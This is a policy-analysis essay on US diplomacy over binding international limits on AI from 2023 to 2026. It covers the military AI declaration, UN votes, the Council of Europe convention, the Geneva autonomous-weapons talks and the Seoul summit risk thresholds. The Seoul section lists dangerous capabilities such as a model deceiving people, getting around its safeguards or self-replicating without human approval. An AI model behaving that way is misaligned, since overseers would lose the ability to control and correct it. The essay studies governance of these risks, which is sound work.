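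The removal of the clause on nuclear weapons was a bigger change. That clause was the closest the declaration had come to a red line, because it identified a decision that states should not hand to a machine. Most of the countries Washington was courting have no nuclear weapons, so the clause had little to do with their own practice. Even so, the revision made the declaration easier to endorse and less specific.

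Vice President Harris announced the first 32 endorsements of the declaration on 1 November 2023, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, put the number at 47 later that month. By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed it and were planning three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

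The important countries missing from the endorsers of the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) were China, Russia and India. Israel did not endorse it either. China had joined a vaguer call to action at the same Hague summit, as had every other permanent member of the Security Council except Russia, which the hosts had not invited. China was evidently willing to support general language on military AI, but not a list of practices that the United States had drawn from its own policies. If the administration could not bring China or Russia into a voluntary arrangement, it would have had a harder time bringing them into a binding one.

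Campaigners for a treaty disliked the declaration from the start. Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) called it a significant step backwards from Washington's own position. The six-country proposal in Geneva had accepted that some autonomous weapons must be prohibited and others regulated, and the declaration did neither. In the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), Michael Klare welcomed the principles but pointed out that any state could endorse them and then violate them "with impunity".

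Klare's criticism is hard to answer. The charge of backsliding is weaker, because Washington did not withdraw the Geneva proposal, and it submitted the draft articles, including the prohibitions, three months after unveiling the declaration. Endorsing the declaration also did not require states to give up on a treaty. Austria, a leading advocate of binding rules on autonomous weapons, agreed to help chair the working groups.

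### The General Assembly resolution of March 2024

The administration's main achievement on civilian AI at the United Nations was a resolution that the General Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. The United States led the drafting, and more than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. The resolution concerns "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development and excludes military uses.

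Much of it deals with sharing the benefits of AI with poorer countries. Governments also encouraged one another to develop safeguards and to test systems before and after release. In one paragraph that comes fairly close to a prohibition, the Assembly called on states and others to refrain from or stop using AI systems that are impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law, or that pose undue risks to human rights.

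This paragraph is not a red line in the campaigners' sense, because it identifies no particular system or behaviour and lets each government decide which systems it covers. But the resolution's adoption shows that a cooperative American government could lead all 193 members to a common text on AI, with Chinese support, in an election year. CSIS places the resolution among several steps by which Biden's diplomats embraced a role for international institutions in governing AI. Supporters of the contingent explanation can fairly cite it as evidence that a non-binding agreement on red lines was achievable, though governments would still have had to agree on the specific prohibitions that this text avoided.

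### The Council of Europe convention

The United States spent two years helping to write the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which contains binding rules, and signed it on 5 September 2024. This is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the structural explanation, which holds that lasting conditions stopped any likely American government from accepting such rules.

The Council of Europe began preparing for a binding AI convention in 2019, and a negotiating committee took over in 2022. The United States took part as an observer without a vote. Even so, it and the European Commission dominated the talks, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on interviews about the negotiations. The Biden administration thought the convention could build agreement among democracies on how governments should use AI. It also saw the treaty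 as a tool in its contest with China.

American negotiators did not want to act before Congress had decided whether and how to regulate AI. They therefore argued for high-level principles and tried to limit the treaty to uses of AI by public authorities. *EU's AI ambitions at risk*, a Euractiv article from June 2023, reported that the United States had been trying to narrow the scope from the first day, with support from Britain, Canada and Israel. The United States had also persuaded the committee to draft in private, which excluded civil-society groups and companies.

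The United States proposed that the convention cover only public bodies unless a state chose to extend it to companies. The EU preferred to cover companies unless a state opted out. The default makes a considerable difference because a government that wants to avoid a fight with its technology industry can leave it unchanged. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* reported that the United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and Japan had threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies.

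The final text was a compromise. It requires states to apply the convention to public authorities and to companies working on their behalf (Council of Europe, 2024). States must also "address risks and impacts" from other companies, but each state can choose to apply the convention's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures", and must declare its choice. The explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) says that new legislation is not necessarily required and that voluntary measures can be enough. Washington could have argued that the promises AI companies had already made to the White House counted towards its obligations.

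The US proposal would have let a state take on no obligations regarding private companies, but the final text did not go that far. American pressure was one reason for the loose wording. Another was that France, Germany and several other EU members cared more about attracting many signatories than about an ambitious text. The concession made little difference to them at home, because the EU's AI Act would bind companies in their markets anyway.

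The convention has other large gaps:

- States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, whoever carries them out, though those activities must still comply with other international law.
- National defence is outside its scope entirely. The drafters took this exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute, so it would have been there without any American pressure.
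- Research and development on systems that are not yet available for use is exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Civil-society groups warned in an open letter that the draft treaty's combined exemptions for companies and national security would leave people with "little meaningful protection" (quoted in Global Governance Institute, *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty*). A committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly welcomed the treaty but regretted that it did not cover public and private actors equally (PACE 2024).

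### Whether the convention contains a red line

One clause, in Article 16, obliges each state to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban", or other suitable measures, for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The clause only requires each state to assess for itself whether a use of AI is incompatible with those values. If the state finds that it is, it can choose between a ban and a milder measure. The explanatory report advises states to consider bans only for unacceptable risks, to check whether other measures could reduce the risk, and to review any ban so that they can lift it later. One party could ban AI scoring of citizens while its neighbour permitted it, and both would be complying with the treaty. CircleID's *The World's First Treaty on AI* (2024) warned that the clause could therefore make national rules more fragmented.

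The three red lines described at the start make a useful test.

| Proposed red line | Nearest provision | What a party must do |
|---|---|---|
| No AI authority to launch nuclear weapons | National defence is outside the scope | Nothing |
| No self-replication without human authorisation | Risk management for systems within the scope; most research before release is exempt | Identify and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, by means it chooses |
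| No undisclosed impersonation of humans | Notice to people who are interacting with an AI system | "Seek to ensure" notice, "as appropriate for the context" |

The duty on impersonation comes closest, but it requires only an effort, not a result, and the drafters allowed exceptions such as police operations. The research exemption matters most for frontier systems. A model that copied itself out of a laboratory would do its damage before the developer released it, and the convention mostly does not cover that stage. Its drafters were thinking about discrimination, privacy and democratic institutions rather than the loss of human control that motivates many red-lines campaigners.

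The convention therefore contains no red line, though it is binding and requires each state to have a procedure through which it might adopt its own prohibitions. The Biden administration went no further towards binding international limits on AI, and it had tried to make even these obligations narrower. This case is consistent only with a more modest version of the structural explanation, in which Washington was willing to accept binding rules on AI when they did not affect its armed forces and let it decide how to treat its companies.

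### Ratification, and the American position since 2025

The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and no other signatory had done so by 23 October. Because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, the convention still needed all three of the required ratifications by members.

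The Dutch Treaty Database lists 21 signatories to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The United States is still one of them, but it has neither ratified the convention nor declared how it would deal with private companies. Biden left office four and a half months after the signing. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration complained that many international efforts promoted "burdensome regulations" and, as CSIS notes, cultural agendas at odds with American values. An administration with that view is very unlikely to ask the Senate to approve the convention.

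Ten of the convention's 21 signatories signed after Trump took office. Canada and Japan did so on 11 February 2025, during the Paris summit at which the United States refused to sign a much weaker declaration. The change in US policy evidently did not deter other governments from signing. Britain and Norway signed on the first day, but neither had ratified two years later, although neither needed American approval to do so. Some governments may have seen less reason to hurry once the United States had lost interest, but slow ratification is common and would probably have held the convention back under a more supportive president too.

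The signatories have also used the freedom that American negotiators pushed for. Norway and the EU declared that they would apply the convention's principles to private companies, the EU through its AI Act. Ukraine chose to take "other appropriate measures" instead.

### The Senate, and what a president can do without it

If Harris had won and wanted to ratify the convention or something stronger, she would have needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate, or 67 votes if all 100 senators voted. Republicans held 53 seats after the November 2024 elections. With the same Senate results, Harris would have needed at least 20 Republican votes, even if every Democrat and allied independent supported her.

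The United States has joined a Council of Europe treaty before, the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. It signed that convention in November 2001, and the Senate approved it nearly five years later, in August 2006. A delay of the same length would have put approval of the AI convention in 2029, and the cybercrime treaty was politically easier because few senators would object to fighting computer crime.

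Executive agreements bind the United States under international law just as treaties do, but they don't need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Some rest on an Act of Congress, which needs only ordinary majorities in both houses. Congress approved Richard Nixon's 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on the number of missile launchers this way. Others rest on the president's own constitutional powers, for example as commander-in-chief, and need no vote.

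A president's powers as commander-in-chief would probably cover a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, but a ban on a class of weapons would be harder. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 requires a treaty or legislation for agreements that would limit American armaments in a militarily significant way. A broad prohibition on autonomous weapons might well fall under that rule.

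Binding companies is even harder, because a president needs authority from a statute, and Biden had already stretched the existing ones quite far. In an October 2023 executive order, he used the Korean War-era Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report on their training and safety tests. This requirement fell far short of a ban, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

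These constraints may help explain the American position in Strasbourg. The administration had few tools beyond executive orders within existing law, as Hoxtell points out, and no comprehensive statute to guide its negotiators. A president can tell federal agencies how to use AI but has much less power over what OpenAI or Google does. Confining the convention to public authorities protected American companies and also matched what Biden could deliver. It is difficult to say which mattered more. Either way, the legal limits would have outlasted Biden unless a later Congress had changed the law.

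Here, a successor free to change policy could have done better than one who kept it unchanged. Congress passes laws after disasters that it would not have passed before them, and a president who asked for AI legislation amid the alarm of 2026 might have found a majority. The legislation would still have had to pass before or alongside a binding agreement on private developers, leaving very little of the year for anything else.

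### Whether officials wanted binding limits

The official texts leave some room for the possibility that Biden's team privately hoped for more. The public evidence for this is thin.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in a September 2022 speech that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced chips. Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, told the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that leading in AI was fundamental to national security. Seeking a lead is compatible with an agreement, since governments have signed arms-control treaties while competing hard. But Sullivan and Buchanan were among the officials best placed to promote binding limits, and on both occasions they were explaining why America had to stay ahead.

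Hoxtell's interviews give more direct evidence, at least about the Council of Europe talks. They suggest that the administration sincerely wanted a binding text on how democracies use AI in government, but not that it wanted international prohibitions on what developers may build. The motive of outcompeting China also fits poorly with a universal treaty, which would have needed Chinese consent.

The administration drew some red lines at home. In October 2024 the White House issued a framework for AI in national security that prohibited certain uses. Agencies could not, for instance, remove a human from actions critical to a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. Biden's officials therefore had no objection in principle to forbidding particular uses of AI, but they preferred to do it through policies that Washington wrote, interpreted and could change. In November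 2024 Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not make this a treaty.

In its reply of March 2023, the State Department urged supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons to back the joint proposal as an intermediate step towards "the legally-binding instrument that they desire". The department described the treaty as something other countries wanted, which is a small clue to its own attitude.

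### Whether voluntary rules were a first step

Defenders of Biden's approach can reply that treaties often develop from nonbinding texts. In 1963 the General Assembly declared principles for the use of outer space, and four years later governments put many of them into the Outer Space Treaty. On this view, counting each voluntary text against the administration is unfair, because governments learn what they can agree on through such texts. The State Department made the same argument for its joint proposal, describing it as work that a responsible treaty would require anyway.

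Voluntary AI principles have already become binding law, within about five years. The explanatory report to the Council of Europe convention lists the voluntary texts that its drafters took into account, including the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, and the G7's code of conduct for developers. The convention's definition of an AI system comes from the OECD. American officials helped produce these voluntary texts under both Trump and Biden.

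In the process, though, governments mostly gave legal force to what they had already accepted. The OECD's principles were general, and so are the duties in the convention. The argument supports the contingent explanation only if Biden's voluntary texts contained prohibitions that a later treaty could adopt, or at least moved toward such prohibitions.

The administration's position on autonomous weapons shifted somewhat. It proposed a code of conduct in 2021, sponsored draft articles with a section on prohibited weapons in 2023, and then accepted a mandate that left the legal form open. If the US had continued on that course, a later Democratic administration might have accepted a treaty restating the law of war. The Political Declaration, by contrast, gained endorsers between February and November 2023 but lost its most specific commitment, the nuclear principle, which the administration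 then had to restore through talks with China. The General Assembly resolution contained no named prohibition that a treaty could adopt.

The reply is also more convincing over ten years than over two. The campaigners had a modest goal, a resolution or joint statement that would start negotiations by the end of 2026. That would have suited an administration that was good at getting large groups of countries to support non-binding texts. Even here the record is mixed, because Washington had refused to start negotiations on autonomous weapons.

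A binding result by that date would have been much harder to reach through these texts. The most obvious legal route was to add prohibitions to the Council of Europe convention, whose preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues. The conference of the parties is responsible for considering such additions, but it cannot meet until the convention is in force. To enter into force by the end of 2026, the convention needed its fifth ratification by 31 August. It had only one by then, and an American ratification would have brought the total to two.

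## How US conduct at the United Nations changed and what stayed the same

Governments vote on similar texts about military AI at the United Nations every autumn, so their votes allow a fairly direct comparison of US policy before and after January 2025. The United States voted for these texts under Biden and against their successors under Trump in 2025. But it opposed negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons, the proposal closest to a red line, under both presidents.

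The UN General Assembly adopts resolutions by vote, so no single state can block one. Drafts on disarmament go first to the Assembly's First Committee, which has the same 193 members. In Geneva, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) can write a binding protocol, but they decide by consensus, so one objection can stop it.

### Votes in the General Assembly

| Subject and date | For–against–abstaining | US vote | What the Assembly asked for |
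|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2023 | 152–4–11 | Yes | A report by the secretary-general and a place on the next year's agenda |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166–3–15 | Yes | Two days of informal consultations in New York |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164–6–7 | No | CCW members to finish drafting elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations" |
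| Autonomous weapons, autumn 2026 | 163 in favour | Unconfirmed | Successor to the 2025 text |
| AI in the military domain, December 2024 | Large majority, with Russia against | Yes | A report by the secretary-general on states' views |
| AI in the military domain, December 2025 | 167–5–5 | No | Three days of informal exchanges in Geneva |
| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | 118–9–44 | No | Human control over nuclear command systems |

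Human Rights Watch (2024) gives the totals for 2023 and 2024, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) gives those for 2025. The 2026 figure is from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. A US vote in favour in 2026 would have been surprising, because US diplomats in Geneva were arguing against a treaty that autumn.

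First Committee votes suggest that support for the resolutions on autonomous weapons was broad and fairly flat, and that few governments followed the United States when it changed sides. In 2023, 164 states backed the text, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023). The count slipped to 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025. Support in the General Assembly seems to jump between 2023 and 2024, probably because fewer delegates were present for the 2023 vote. The Assembly held that vote on 22 December, seven weeks after the Committee had voted on the same text, and many delegates may already have left.

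### The switch on military AI

The change is clearest in the resolutions on AI in the military domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored in both years. In 2024 the United States voted for their proposal to have the secretary-general collect governments' views on uses of military AI other than autonomous weapons.

The sponsors returned with an updated text in November 2025. The Dutch delegate told the First Committee that the main new element was three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, and that the sponsors did not presume a fixed endpoint (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting*, 2025). The Committee approved the text by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025)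 gives 163 votes in favour. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against.

The American delegation said that the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The delegation was objecting to what the talks might lead to, since three days of discussion could not control anything.

The wording closely followed Kratsios's rejection of "centralized control and global governance" at the Security Council six weeks earlier. That same week, campaigners and officials from several countries met at AI Safety Connect, a New York event meant to encourage discussion of global red lines. Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety* reported that no US official spoke there. The United States had itself convened a Security Council meeting on AI the year before.

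Other countries' behaviour suggests that the new text does not explain the change in the US vote. Russia voted against the resolution in both years. Its delegate complained in 2025 that the sponsors were promoting an exclusively Western approach based on "responsible use", a phrase from the title of the Biden administration's Political Declaration. The Trump administration was opposing a text that Russia disliked partly because it resembled earlier US policy. Belarus said that its reasons for abstaining had not changed since 2024. Britain and France, which faced the same technology and many of the same security worries as the United States, co-sponsored the 2025 resolution. If the added meeting or a more dangerous world had been the main reason for the US switch, at least some close allies would probably have switched too.

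The vote had little practical effect, and the exchanges went ahead in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) notes that they were the first such gathering under UN auspices. Washington also did not abandon all UN work on the subject. In October 2026 Robin Geiss, head of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, said that its new centre on AI, peace and security had received money from all five major nuclear powers, including the United States (ABC News, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, 2026). The institute is drawing up voluntary guidelines for industry. The administration seems to have been more willing to pay for research and advice than to vote for a process that might end in rules.

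### Autonomous weapons and nuclear command

The United States also switched from yes to no on autonomous weapons, but the sponsors had significantly changed the text. In 2025 the Assembly called on CCW members to complete their draft elements with a view to future negotiations. In separate votes on some paragraphs, five states opposed this call, but none, including the United States, opposed the paragraph encouraging further exchanges. Israel moved from abstaining to voting no in the same year. Bruun and colleagues think the change of administration probably helps explain the American and Israeli shifts, along with rising geopolitical tension and each government's view of the wording.

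The United States voted against the third resolution of 2025, in which the Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those with AI in them. This demand is close to one of the campaigners' red lines, and Biden had endorsed a similar principle with Xi a year earlier, so the vote looks at first like strong evidence of a policy turn.

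However, France and Britain also voted no. The three governments often vote together against resolutions on nuclear disarmament, and this demand was part of a text that referred to the eventual total elimination of nuclear weapons. The demand was also broader than the Biden–Xi statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could promise that a human will decide on a launch and still want software to run parts of its communications network without close supervision. This was the Assembly's first resolution on the subject, so there is no earlier American vote to compare it with. A Harris administration might well have opposed it too.

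### The summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea also started the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits outside the UN. American participation followed the same pattern as the votes.

At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, both the United States and China joined the call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, the United States was among about 60 countries that endorsed a "Blueprint for Action", but China did not endorse it. The organisers postponed the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, from September 2025 to February 2026. There, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the final document, but the United States and China did not.

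All three texts were non-binding, so the United States withdrew from a political commitment rather than an emerging treaty. Its absence is unlikely to fully explain the fall in endorsements, because China had already dropped out in 2024, when the United States was still taking part.

### What the comparison leaves uncertain

The before-and-after comparison is weaker because several things changed at once. AI systems became more capable, and armed forces relied on them more. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), summarising a *Washington Post* investigation, reports that US forces used an Anthropic chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. A Democratic president in 2026 might have heard from commanders who had more to lose from restrictions than they had in 2024. But that war might not have happened under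 another president, so a comparison with a hypothetical Harris administration cannot simply assume that it would have.

The texts also depended partly on which US administration was in office. Sponsors generally revise a draft until the governments whose support they most want will back it. US support in 2024 therefore reflects both what Biden's officials were willing to back and what they had persuaded others to leave out.

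Judging by the allies' votes, the change of administration is the most likely cause of the US switch on military AI. The votes are weaker evidence about the US position on binding limits. Voting for a report or a two-day meeting commits a government to almost nothing, and Biden's delegates never had to vote in the Assembly on opening treaty negotiations, because the sponsors had not asked for them.

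### Opposition to a negotiating mandate before 2025

According to Human Rights Watch, they had not asked because a small number of states, "notably the United States", vigorously opposed it. The First Committee approved the 2024 resolution on 5 November, the day of the US presidential election, and the full Assembly adopted it on 2 December, when Biden was still president. Human Rights Watch co-founded the campaign for a treaty and has an interest in blaming the governments that resist one, but its account fits what the State Department had been saying in public since 2021.

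Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian diplomat who played a key part in the resolution, regretted that it provided for only two days of consultations and did not focus more explicitly on regulation (Klare 2024, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*). Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the resolution.

The General Assembly decides by majority, so Austria and its partners could probably have put a negotiating mandate to a vote and won. Instead they accepted a weaker text, presumably because they valued the support of countries that build these weapons. American opposition therefore influenced the outcome even though the United States has no veto in the Assembly.

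In Geneva the United States did have a veto, because the expert group worked by consensus. Human Rights Watch lists the United States, India, Israel and Russia as the states that repeatedly used the consensus rule to block proposals for a binding instrument. The group had until the end of 2026 to carry out its 2023 mandate. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text", a draft he updated after each round of discussion.

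By 2025 many governments favoured prohibiting autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with the law of war and limiting the rest. Most also liked the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", though they disagreed about its legal force. Austria and Pakistan argued that existing law already requires such control, while the United States called it useful guidance, not a legal duty.

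In September 2025 Brazil announced, on behalf of 42 countries, that they were ready to start negotiations on the basis of the rolling text. The 42 included France and Germany but none of the six countries that had sponsored the 2023 draft articles with the United States. A year later more than 70 states were ready, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Support for starting talks grew after the policy turn, although the governments in favour had not agreed that the result should be binding.

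### The Geneva talks in 2026

The expert group finished its report in early September 2026. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced on 5 September that 128 states had reached consensus and called it an important step in regulating lethal autonomous weapons (The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026)).

The states had agreed on much less than the chair's draft contained. The *Washington Post* reported, based on documents and three people familiar with the talks, that American and Russian diplomats cut one provision after another over roughly 15 hours behind closed doors. They removed requirements for weapons to work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, a clause obliging users to consider ethics, and a provision for humans to verify targets identified by AI before a strike. Each country brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice the size of other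 delegations, and smaller teams struggled to keep up.

It is unclear how many of these cuts Biden's diplomats would have made. They had promoted rigorous testing and shutdown controls in the Political Declaration, so they might have accepted the word "reliable". But a duty to verify every target would rule out the automatic modes of the Aegis and Patriot air defences, so American negotiators under any president would probably have sought at least an exception for such systems.

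Before the CCW's Review Conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching negotiations. The United States had set out its own position in a working paper dated 4 November. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) describes its proposal for five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument. The United States argued that governments could update voluntary rules more quickly as technology changed, and that a treaty would create separate rules for the countries that ratified it. It also argued that autonomy could reduce harm to civilians, and that nobody had established a need for new prohibitions.

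Much of this could have come from Biden's officials. The two administrations differed mainly in their openness. Biden's State Department said the time was not right for a treaty and did not block the 2023 mandate. The Trump administration said a treaty was unnecessary and tried to settle in advance that any instrument would be non-binding.

The conference opened on Monday 16 November and was in trouble at once, because Russia blocked the agenda. Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. But members had to agree on every word. Løvold describes how the text then shrank:

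- By Thursday evening the operative parts were all in square brackets, the diplomats' sign for disputed wording. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon delegates saw a proposal for a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. Hardly anyone seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
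- During the night the majority offered a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably become a protocol, and then the same without the presumption.
- At around 2 a.m. on Saturday the text was down to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force left open. Russia reportedly still objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions".
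- By 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had gone.

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. Løvold reports no separate American objection to the 2 a.m. text. The United States may have been willing to accept the text, or may have had no need to object while Russia was objecting.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States, and The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* also listed Israel among the opponents.

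### Whether a willing United States could have changed the result in Geneva

If the American delegation had arrived in September 2026 wanting a binding protocol, that would have been a bigger change than keeping Biden's policy, since his officials did not want one. It would have required either a Democratic successor who had reconsidered that position or the treaty champion described earlier.

The expert report would probably have been somewhat stronger without the ten American lawyers who were also seeking cuts. Russian diplomats would have had to make every cut themselves and might have let a few words through. But the other delegations knew that Russia could still have rejected the whole report.

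At the Review Conference, American support would have added to an already large majority, but it would not have changed the rule that let a single state block agreement. Russia had blocked the agenda on the first day. On the last night it rejected the word "negotiate", even though the majority had already given up nearly everything of substance to win its agreement. Either objection was enough on its own.

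Russia seems unlikely to have accepted a binding protocol in 2026 just to avoid being isolated. When the United States voted for the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, Russia voted against it with only Belarus and North Korea, even though the text had no legal force and no negotiating mandate. Russia did later accept the word "elaborate", and governments sometimes dislike being the only one to object. An American president might also have offered something in exchange, perhaps on sanctions or Ukraine, but no administration was likely to concede much for a treaty on this subject. Israel and India had also resisted a binding instrument, and either could have used the consensus rule to block one.

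Russia's refusal was therefore enough on its own to prevent the launch of treaty negotiations in Geneva, and if Russia had relented, the United States would probably have blocked a binding mandate itself. The change in US policy made the opposition larger and the September report weaker, but it was not the decisive cause of the result in November.

### The General Assembly as a way round

The consensus rule applies only in forums that have adopted it. The General Assembly can open treaty negotiations by a vote, which requires at most a two-thirds majority, not counting abstentions. If all 193 members voted for or against, that would be 129 votes. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that support a binding instrument and about a dozen that oppose one. In 2013, the Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus on it.

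The contingent explanation is strongest in the Assembly, where Russia's objection alone could not have stopped negotiations. If Human Rights Watch is right about 2024, American opposition was the main reason the sponsors left out a negotiating mandate. US support would have removed that obstacle and might have won over some of the United States' partners from the 2023 draft articles. The Assembly could then have ordered talks in December 2024 or December 2025.

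The first date is impossible under Biden's actual policy because the objections came from his own officials. The second requires a President Harris to reverse that policy within a year of taking office, without the alarm about AI that built up in 2026. She would have had some reason to do so, since dozens of governments were ready to negotiate and an American delegation could have protected systems such as Patriot by helping to write the definitions. Her military advisers would have objected that Russia would stay outside the treaty and keep building the weapons.

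The sponsors had their own reasons for waiting. Most governments still regarded the CCW as the best forum because the main military powers belong to it, and they were cautious in other forums while the expert group's mandate ran to the end of 2026. American support might not have persuaded them to abandon the CCW before they knew the outcome of the Review Conference.

If the Assembly had ordered talks in December 2025, negotiators might just have finished a treaty in 2026. States finished the treaty banning nuclear weapons less than seven months after the Assembly decided to begin talks, though the nuclear powers were not there to slow them down. Ratification would have taken longer, so the new treaty would probably not have been in force by the end of 2026. It would have bound only the states that joined. Russia would not have joined, and China, which abstained on autonomous weapons in 2024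 and 2025, might not have either. The treaty would also have covered only weapons and none of the red lines for frontier models.

The campaigners' more modest goal was to start negotiations, and US support could well have made the difference there, at least for autonomous weapons. But by their own count, the governments that wanted a treaty had enough votes to start negotiations without the United States, although they had not used those votes as of early December 2026.

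## Whether other governments turned away from limits for their own reasons

A US president who wanted binding limits on AI would have needed partners. Between 2023 and 2026, several of the most likely ones, including France, Britain and the European Union, put less weight on the dangers of AI and more on growth. Governments that changed course before the US election of 5 November 2024 were not reacting to the 2025 change in US policy, but those that did so after Trump took office on 20 January 2025, while the US was threatening tariffs, may well have been. Later changes without obvious US pressure could have been due to either US policy or the governments' own reasons.

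### The Seoul pledge on severe risks

Governments came closest to working on red lines for frontier AI at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the second in a series that Britain started at Bletchley Park. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative planned to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be "severe absent appropriate mitigations".

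They described two kinds of dangerous capability. The first was that a model might meaningfully help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons. The second was that it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting around its safeguards, or replicating and adapting without explicit human approval. The replication example is very close to the red line on self-replication that campaigners proposed sixteen months later.

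The United States signed the ministers' agreement at the AI Seoul Summit, as did Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, India and Israel. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, MLex (2024) reported. The plan was weaker than the "red lines" described in the headline of Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, because a developer who added safeguards could continue, as under the companies' own Seoul commitments. The ministers did not say what governments would do about a model that crossed a red line. They also set no firm deadline, stating only "the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France.

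The OECD held a public consultation on AI risk thresholds from 26 July to 10 September 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on OECD inquiry into establishing risk thresholds*. It also surveyed experts. OECD (2025) summarises the preliminary results, which researchers presented on 14 November 2024, nine days after the US election. The 166 experts and 45 contributors to the consultation broadly agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that outsiders should be able to verify them. They disagreed about what should happen when a model crossed one.

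Participants at the same meeting considered a 2025 project to look for technically achievable and politically feasible red lines in high-risk industries. One expert thought it timely because the first provisions of the EU's AI Act were about to take effect, but warned that bans could also stop useful applications. The group settled instead on writing scenarios of how AI might develop.

The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds* urged the Seoul signatories to take the first steps towards common thresholds at the Paris summit in February 2025. Instead, Britain's AI Security Institute and the OECD organised an expert discussion. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants compared AI with aviation, where the US regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing. But AI developers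 have too little data on past incidents to estimate risks that precisely. The organisers ended with a list of open questions, including what to do when a model crosses a threshold.

Transformer's *Leaked* reported that a draft of the Paris leaders' declaration built on none of the commitments from earlier summits. In the final version, leaders acknowledged those commitments but set no thresholds.

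Biden was president for all but three weeks of the period between the Seoul and Paris summits, and his government had signed the pledge. Officials may have become discouraged after November, knowing that Trump would take office. But the pledge was already behind schedule before US policy changed. Ministers had not decided in May what to do about a model that crosses a threshold, which was the hardest question, and the experts had not settled it by the autumn.

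### How France set the agenda for Paris

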